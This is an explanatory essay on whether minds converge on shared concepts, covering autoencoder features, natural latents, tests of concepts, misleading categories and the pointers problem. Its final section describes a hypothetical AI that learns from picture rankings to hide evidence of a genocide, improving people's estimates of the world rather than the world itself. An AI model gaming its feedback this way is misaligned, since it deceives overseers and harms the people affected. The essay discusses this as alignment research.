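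The unmatched features may still contain shared information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activity and the preservation of its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. But in artificial data with known features, groups of unstable features covered the same small set of dimensions in every run.

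Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle with features for morning, afternoon, evening and night, and another might have four features that each start three hours later. The two sets describe the same circle, but no feature in one closely matches a feature in the other. Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares whole collections of latents, so its conclusion can hold even if few individual features match.

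### Scoring features by condensation

In April 2026, one researcher tried to judge features by their condensation score, the number of bits someone has to read to answer questions about the data. The features came from small language models, using a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which the activity varies most), and random directions as a control. The researcher turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept by choosing a threshold, and defined the concept's scope as the word positions with which it shared information.

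The first test used artificial sequences of eight items with seven planted concepts. One concept covered all eight items, two covered half of the items each, and four covered neighbouring pairs. Each concept was true 15% of the time. The autoencoder's features closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing every item separately and the ideal score. At their best threshold, each feature was active 15% of the time, which matches the planted rate even though the score contained no information about it. The other two methods did much worse.

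The autoencoder also led on 50,000 openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about nearly every word in the opening. The top principal component only indicated whether the last word was a grammatical one such as "the".

The order changed in a third test, where principal components did better than the autoencoder. The language model GPT-2 small was given five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and its task was to continue with the second. The shared concept was the identity of the first word, which was one of 50 and so takes log2 50, or 5.6 bits, to specify. Limited to four features, the autoencoder used each one for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". Four such features provide about 0.56 bits about the word, because 92% of the time none of them is active. Each principal component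 feature was active for about a fifth of the words, and four such features can provide up to 2.9 bits. The lead of principal components shrank when the researcher reduced the choice to eight words.

A method scores higher when it is designed for the kind of concept being tested. Sparse autoencoders are designed for concepts that are rare yes-or-no properties, such as "this is a fairy-tale opening", and are less suited to a choice among 50 words. The result is useful for choosing tools, but it depends on about a dozen decisions in the procedure. It also doesn't test Eisenstat's theorem. To do that, researchers could take two sets of features that both score well, perhaps from different random seeds, and measure whether the two collections of features at each scope determine each other.

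### Shared data and shared designs

An obvious objection to all the evidence for convergence is that the networks learned from similar data, shaped by people. People took the photographs, chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Captions describe scenes in human categories, so a network that learns from them may acquire those categories whether or not they are natural in any deeper sense. Koepke and colleagues would expect broad agreement between pictures and text from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

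Some of the results support this objection. Three of the text models that Jha and colleagues used were built on the same earlier network, BERT. Among these three, the right text came first at least 99% of the time without any translation, probably in large part because they share that origin. Shuffling captions doesn't answer the objection, because it only shows that the agreement isn't due to chance. The agreement would exceed chance whether it came from shared data or from a shared world.

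The objection is less of a problem for the theorem about natural latents, because similar data is one way to satisfy its assumption that both agents make the same predictions. It mainly weakens the further claim that minds with very different experience would also converge. Agreement that comes from human text is still useful for finding human concepts in a language model, but it may not extend to a system that learns mainly from instruments or simulations.

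The training method can also affect the result when the data are the same. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs. With plain training, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for matching distances or neighbours, however much data they used. With a penalty on large weights, a common practice, the runs agreed reliably once there was enough data. In another simple model, they compared networks with two training goals. With enough data, the order of distances matched in 94 of 96 pairs, although the distances themselves still differed. Several of their predictions failed in more realistic image networks, so these results show only that the training method can matter.

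To separate the explanations, an experimenter could build a simulated world in which the latents are known. In a simulated field of flowers, for example, one network might receive pictures and another sonar echoes, with no human labels in either. The experimenter would then vary three things independently:

- whether the world contains two species or has the same range of heights and colours without any correlation between them
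- whether the networks also receive labels, including arbitrary ones such as "tall or yellow"
- whether the networks share a design and training method

If the structure of the world produces shared concepts, networks of different designs should encode the species even when trained without labels, and this agreement should disappear in the world without species. If labels produce them, networks trained with the same arbitrary labels should agree about "tall or yellow" in both worlds, and unlabelled networks should agree about little. If design has an effect, similar networks should agree more closely than different ones in the same world. Because the experimenter knows which species each plant belongs to, they could also estimate how many bits about the species each network contains, instead of inferring agreement from neighbours.

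## Checking a concept against the world it describes

In a simulated field of flowers, the experimenter knows each plant's species. Nobody has the correct answers for the real world, and observers who agree can all be wrong. For much of the eighteenth century, for example, most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that wood, charcoal and metals supposedly released into the air when they burned or rusted. The theory explained a wide range of facts. Chemists thought a candle in a closed jar went out because air could absorb only so much phlogiston, and that heating rust with charcoal turned it back into iron because the charcoal returned the missing phlogiston.

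Two chemists who believed that burning releases phlogiston could share the concept of phlogiston as fully as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing a substance. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier showed that the metals combine with part of the air, which he later named oxygen.

Phlogiston, like Ptolemy's epicycles, did not exist, but the concept still summarised a real pattern. Burning and rusting are related, and charcoal can reverse rusting. Someone who knows Lavoisier's theory can work out nearly all of this, because the materials that chemists considered rich in phlogiston are roughly those that can still combine with oxygen.

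A latent variable, such as a factor calculated from test scores, is more than shorthand for correlations if it predicts results that played no part in calculating it. Some statisticians think only the correlations matter. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers name such factors and then treat them as real things. Everitt considered "verbal ability" shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, but he agreed that latent variables can help a scientist who is willing to assume that they stand for something in a theory.

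### Four checks

| Check | Procedure | The concept fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Learn the concept from some cases, then use it to predict properties of new cases that nobody has looked at yet | The predictions are no better than without the concept |
| Recovery | Estimate the latent separately from different parts of the world | The estimates differ by more than their likely errors |
| Intervention | Change the thing the concept refers to and leave everything else alone | The expected effects don't follow |
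| Comparison | Repeat the other checks with a rival grouping | The rival does better |

The easiest way to check a concept is to test what it predicts, though this is also the easiest check to do badly. If a psychologist estimates verbal ability from five tests, the estimate will fit those five fairly well whether or not the tests measure a single real ability. Predicting scores on a sixth test, or who will later become a translator, would be better evidence. The choice of properties to predict also matters. Phlogiston theory could explain why a candle goes out in a sealed jar, but it had trouble explaining why metals gain weight when they burn.

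For recovery, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a quick, informal check of mediation and redundancy. In their example, Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy of only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines meet both conditions as a latent between the two pictures. All of Alice's lines would fail redundancy, because Bob's picture doesn't contain her purple ones. Half of the green lines would fail mediation, because the pictures would still have the other half in common.

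One case of recovery helped settle whether atoms exist. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jittering of grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10^23. This agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if molecules were only a convenient way of talking.

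A failed test is harder to interpret, because parts with too little data, such as single rolls of a die, can give estimates that disagree even if the latent is real.

In the comments on *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth reports trying a rough form of this check on an image-generating network. He measured which of the network's internal settings affected each part of a picture. He expected non-adjacent parts to depend strongly on the same few combinations of settings and to have little else in common, and he found basically that. He called this heuristic testing rather than a test of predictions carefully derived from the theory. An earlier experiment, which used a different method on a network that classified handwritten digits, failed because a few misclassified or barely recognised digits dominated the results.

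The same post explains that a thermometer is useful because its readings predict which way heat will flow. When two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms, and this holds for an enormous range of objects. In a world where heat always flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green, and from green to red, no single number could predict the result, because red would have to be higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red. Temperature passes this intervention check because of how heat flows in our world, which no definition could guarantee.

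Intervention also distinguishes a thing from its signs. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading but hardly warms the room, whereas turning on a heater warms the room and raises the reading. Researchers can intervene in a neural network by "steering" a feature, which means artificially raising or lowering its activity. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that features in language models typically responded to only one concept, yet steering one of them often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings. So even if a feature is reliably active when the concept "tree" is present, steering it may also change how the network handles other concepts.

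### Three variables that explain one another

One check needs no candidate latent to start with. Take any three variables in a dataset, A, B and C, and calculate

I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A).

If I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A) are all close to zero, each variable mediates between the other two. With C as the latent and A and B as the observables, I(A;B|C) is the mediation error and the other two quantities are the redundancy errors, so C is a stochastic natural latent. The three conditions are symmetric, so A and B are also stochastic natural latents, each over the other two variables. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes such latents as relatively easy to test for in this way.

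Suppose three programs classify animals as dogs or not, one from the face, one from the bark and one from the genome. Half the animals are dogs, and each program makes independent mistakes 1% of the time. Any two verdicts have 0.86 bits of mutual information, which falls to 0.04 bits once the third verdict is known. With the third verdict as the latent, the three errors add up to 0.12 bits, so the verdicts evidently reflect something in common. If each program is wrong 10% of the time, two verdicts share only 0.32 bits and the errors add up to 0.27 bits. That is barely better than a constant latent, which would leave all 0.32 bits unexplained.

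A triple can also pass trivially. Wentworth and Lorell note that variables that are all independent of one another satisfy every condition of this kind. Coin flips in London, Lima and Lagos, for example, have errors of exactly zero because they share no information. A researcher therefore has to check both that the errors are small and that the variables share a substantial amount of information.

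Copying is a more serious problem. If three encyclopedias took a composer's date of birth from the same mistaken source, their dates agree and pass the test with no error. The test shows only that the encyclopedias match, and checking the composer's real date of birth requires independent evidence, such as a baptism record. Networks trained on the same internet text may also agree because they share a source, even where that source is wrong.

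The number of triples is a practical obstacle. A dataset with 1,000 variables has about 166 million of them, and with limited data some will seem to pass by chance. Anyone who searches this way should repeat the calculation on new data before believing the result.

### Grue emeralds and common mechanisms

Comparing predictive records can't eliminate "grue", Goodman's rival to "green". Grue covers green things examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, and blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so someone who expects all emeralds to be grue has made the same predictions about them as everyone else. They disagree only about emeralds not examined before 2050, which the believer in grue expects to be blue. If those turn out to be green, the believer can choose a later date.

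The theorems about shared concepts avoid this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to observables neither has seen yet. This assumption fails if one of them expects green emeralds and the other expects grue ones.

Goodman's solution was that people are right to rely on "green" because they have long used it in successful predictions. He called such words "entrenched". This describes human practice well, but people's past use of a word is a poor reason for a machine or an alien to prefer the same concept.

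The philosopher Richard Boyd offers a better reason. In his account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No member needs to have all the properties. Robins resemble one another because they interbreed, inherit similar genes and develop in similar ways, so a robin with one leg is still a robin. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb some colours of light and let green through, and nothing known about this process depends on the year.

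Goodman could answer by describing the mechanism in the same strange way, supposing that chromium absorbs different colours in emeralds first examined after 2050. This is logically possible, but anyone who expects blue emeralds then has to predict a change in the physics of chromium, or explain why it would change only in emeralds. People can test a mechanism in many settings besides the original one, so a strange hypothesis about it has more chances to fail.

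Mechanisms also help classify the dolphin, which clusters with fish by its shape and with mammals by its anatomy. Common ancestry explains why dolphins have lungs and produce milk. The physics of moving through water explains why they have fins and a streamlined body. Both mechanisms are real, but ancestry explains many more of the dolphin's properties. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, by the blogger Zack Davis, argues on these grounds that the sailors' category was good enough for sailors but looks worse as people learn more about animals. Davis also considers the objection that someone who isn't a biologist has no reason to care about ancestry. Such a person can reasonably keep using the sailors' category at sea, but will make worse guesses about a dolphin's heart.

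Naming the clusters is a separate question. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* treats "whale" and "fish" as words of ordinary language. It concludes that whales are now not fish, because nearly all educated people are confident that they aren't. On this view, biologists can discover which animals are related, but speakers determine whether "fish" names a group based on ancestry.

A badly chosen category can lead researchers to waste effort looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist. *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others* gives the example of religion. If researchers count many different practices as religion, they may find it in every human culture and start looking for its basis in the brain. If they define it narrowly, they may find cultures without it and see no reason for that search. Boyd's account suggests choosing between the definitions by checking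 whether the practices vary together and whether one cause accounts for them.

### Categories drawn to mislead

People sometimes draw a category badly on purpose. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis imagines a factory where each object has a score from 0 to 7 for blueness and another for how egg-shaped it is. About 48% of the objects are "bleggs", which score high on both and contain the metal vanadium. Another 48% are "rubes", which score low on both and contain none, and the remaining 4% are a mixture. A sorting program labels each object with its category, and other machines use the label to guess the object's properties.

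Davis measures the average squared distance between the guesses and the truth. It is 13.63 if the program announces nothing, 1.38 if it announces the natural categories, and 4.12 if it announces categories with irregular, "gerrymandered" boundaries that count some low-scoring objects as bleggs.

A programmer who owns a share in the factory's supplier may still prefer the irregular boundaries. If the factory pays the supplier $2 for each object the program calls a blegg and $1 for each one it calls a rube, Davis's figures imply that the new boundaries raise the supplier's revenue from $1.44 to about $1.56 per object, or 8%, while tripling the error. The natural categories are better for someone who wants accurate guesses rather than more revenue for the supplier.

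Davis regards such redrawing as equivalent to lying. Suppose a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The seller could be lying, or could have defined "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, which makes the receipt true. A buyer who knows how often the seller lies in the first case, and knows the definition in the second, will expect the same metal from the receipt either way.

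Davis largely accepts the objection that useful categories always depend on someone's purpose. "Poison" groups chemicals that have little in common except that they harm people, and a chemist who had never seen a human would have no reason to group them. The category also varies between species, since chocolate contains a substance that is harmless to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog. But Davis argues that once a purpose determines which properties are worth predicting, the facts determine which categories predict them well. In the factory example, someone who doesn't care about colour can leave blueness out of the calculation, and the natural categories still have the lower error, 0.69 against 1.81.

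This distinction seems right for categories that people use to inform one another, but not every departure from it is deception. Deception requires a speaker to benefit from using a word in one sense while the listener takes it in its ordinary sense. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18, although some younger people are more mature than some older ones. A panel that assessed each person might predict maturity better, but lawmakers chose a birthday because anyone can check it. The rule serves a purpose other than prediction, and nobody is misled about what it means.

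Davis's example also shows a limitation of measuring concepts in bits. Suppose a number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. Learning whether it is odd or even provides 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above or below 4.5. But the average squared error of the best guess falls from 5.25 to only 5 in the first case, and to 1.25 in the second. The two bits would count equally under natural latents and condensation, even though the second is more useful for estimating the number's size.

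Misleading categories also occur in nature. Some harmless butterflies have evolved the wing markings of a poisonous species, and birds avoid both. A bird that sees only the wings groups the two species together, but a biologist who also measures toxins can separate them. A good way to expose a misleading category is therefore to measure a trait that the mimic could not copy or would not benefit from copying.

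### From a gas to a dog

*A Test Suite for Concepts* recommends trying any theory on the paper's list of examples, which ranges from a gas to consciousness, just as programmers rerun the same tests whenever they change their software.

A sealed volume of gas passes every check. Separate regions give the same temperature, and heating the container changes every reading as expected. If a piston lets the gas expand and exchange heat, one also needs the pressure or density. The recovery check can also show which quantity belongs to which parts. When two pistons of different gases push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but may have different temperatures, so pressure is a latent shared by both gases and each temperature belongs to only one.

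Success on gases doesn't show that the theory covers everything in physics. *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?* describes a result that would refute the version of the natural abstraction hypothesis in which every type of natural structure in the world matches some type of word or short phrase. An eddy in a stream is consistent with this version, since it has a shape and a path, much like a solid object, and "eddy" is an ordinary noun. But if fluids contain natural structures that fit no noun, verb, adjective or short phrase, this version is false. Wentworth doubts that anyone will find such structures because evolution would probably have equipped people to use them. *The Plan*, which describes his research programme, proposes checking the mathematics against many more ordinary physical systems.

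The general category of balls is useful for prediction. Roundness alone predicts that an object will roll, for reasons that hold everywhere. It predicts bouncing less reliably, as a bowling ball shows. The test suite's description, "round objects good for throwing", is also partly about what people do with balls. Different minds may also notice different features. One reader of the post mentioned studies in which dogs categorised objects more by size and texture than by shape, so a dog might group a ball with a furry toy instead of an orange.

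The test suite calls one particular ball Bluey. Like the teacup, Bluey is a single object because its shape lasts and its parts move together, but another ball from the same factory has the same shape. If someone secretly swapped the two, an observer would still predict rolling and bouncing correctly but would be wrong about which ball was Bluey. Bluey's continuous history is what identifies it. To check that a person has this concept, one could put a hidden mark on Bluey, shuffle it among identical balls in full view, and ask the person to pick it out.

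The concept of a dog passes the prediction check easily, since a stranger's dog will almost certainly have a far better sense of smell than its owner. Common ancestry and interbreeding are mechanisms of the kind Boyd describes, but they don't draw a sharp line, because dogs can also breed with wolves. An individual dog is easier to identify than an individual ball. The test suite's Fido has nearly the same genome in every hair, so any hair with a root distinguishes him from all other dogs except an identical twin or a clone.

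### Concepts that depend on people

The checks partly support "chair" as a concept, although a reader of the test suite doubted it because chairs have only their use in common. Someone who knows only that an object is a chair can predict that its seat is about 45 centimetres from the floor and that it will bear 100 kilograms. There is also a mechanism, since people make chairs to fit human bodies, and the height of a seat follows from the length of a shin. A visitor who studied only the furniture of an abandoned city would find a loose cluster, but one who had also seen the inhabitants would understand it immediately. "Chair", like "poison", is therefore a good concept for a world that includes people.

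Monogamy is further from physics, but its dependence on human choices doesn't make it arbitrary. Wentworth and Lorell make this point about laws. People can change which laws exist, just as manufacturers can change which clusters of vehicles exist by building something between a minivan and a pickup truck, but nobody can change either just by looking at the same data differently. If many citizens, police officers and courts follow the same laws, an outsider can discover those laws from any large group of them. Likewise, an outsider could learn a society's rules about marriage from its court records, its novels or its gossip. Wentworth and Lorell leave out the mediation condition here, so their argument supports only redundancy.

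The word "monogamy" also has more than one meaning. Many songbirds pair up to raise their young, but genetic tests often show that some chicks in a nest were fathered by another male. Biologists therefore distinguish social monogamy from genetic monogamy. Someone who tested "monogamy" by predicting paternity from shared nests would find that the single concept fails, while the two narrower concepts succeed.

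Consciousness is the hardest item on the list. In human adults, several signs of it usually occur together. A person who sees a flash can report it, act on it deliberately and remember it later, and a general anaesthetic removes all three abilities. But some signs can occur without others. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often point to objects there.

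Animals can't give verbal reports, so one of the main signs of consciousness is unavailable. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle observes that questions about whether animals have some human capacity often lead to unproductive disputes, in which two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. She proposes asking whether the animal's capacity belongs to the same natural kind as the human one, which keeps the question factual. For consciousness, this would mean finding out what mechanism makes its signs occur together in humans, then looking for the same mechanism in an octopus. Researchers don't yet agree on what that mechanism is. Someone who thinks consciousness is more than any mechanism would also say that even a successful search would answer a different question.

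Another reader proposed adding "honesty", because people want AI systems to be honest and it isn't clear that the concept makes sense from every point of view. An ant trap works by deceiving ants, which carry poison home as food, but few people would call its owner dishonest. The reader thought this might be because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. If so, a machine far more capable than humans might not regard misleading people as dishonest either. Others discussed ambushes in war, which deceive the enemy but seem different from waving a white flag and then attacking, because both armies benefit if surrender remains possible.

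One participant attributed the difficulty to the value judgement built into "honesty", as it is into "pest" and "flourishing". Two people may agree on every fact about an ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest, because one of them thinks it was justified, and no prediction could settle that disagreement. The checks can still apply to a narrower concept, such as whether someone's statements match what they believe. That concept predicts a good deal, including whether the person's next statement will be reliable, but it leaves out the approval that makes people want honesty.

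### Valuing what may not exist

A concept that matches nothing in the world is a problem for anyone who cares about the thing it supposedly describes. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help this person.

The difficulty arises because people mostly value the actual state of the things they infer (latents), not their observations. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

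Simple ways of avoiding the problem don't work. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which world is best. A genocide is taking place in one of them, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks a world low only if its pictures show mass graves, so the AI learns that people rank a world higher when its genocide goes unreported, and it learns to improve the person's estimate of the world instead of the world itself.

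Asking people to rank the AI's actions isn't enough either, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions don't fit their concepts at all. A person in the Middle Ages, for example, could not have given a considered opinion about genetic engineering. Watching people's choices can also miss things they value, since someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

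If a concept passes the checks, there is at least something for it to refer to. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of trees. Even a mind with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree provides information about others, and so find the pattern that the human word refers to. Ghosts are different, although they would pass some of the checks. Ghost stories from the same culture resemble one another, so one could recover a typical ghost from any large collection of them. Like the composer's false date of birth, this latent is real, but it is a property of the stories, so making the stories happier would not satisfy a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

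An AI then has two unattractive options. It can adopt the person's model and act on beliefs it knows to be false, or it can use its own, in which the thing the person values doesn't exist. Sometimes the person can value something real in its place. Someone who hopes that a grandmother's ghost is content might, on reflection, care most about honouring her wishes. But whether that is an acceptable replacement depends on what the person values, so we can't decide it for them with a better theory of concepts.

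Even a concept that fits the world can be hard to point to. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work observed that if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" probably is too. A researcher looking for "good" inside a machine might find a mixture of the two. Telling them apart requires examples of things that seem good but aren't, which are the examples people are most likely to mislabel.
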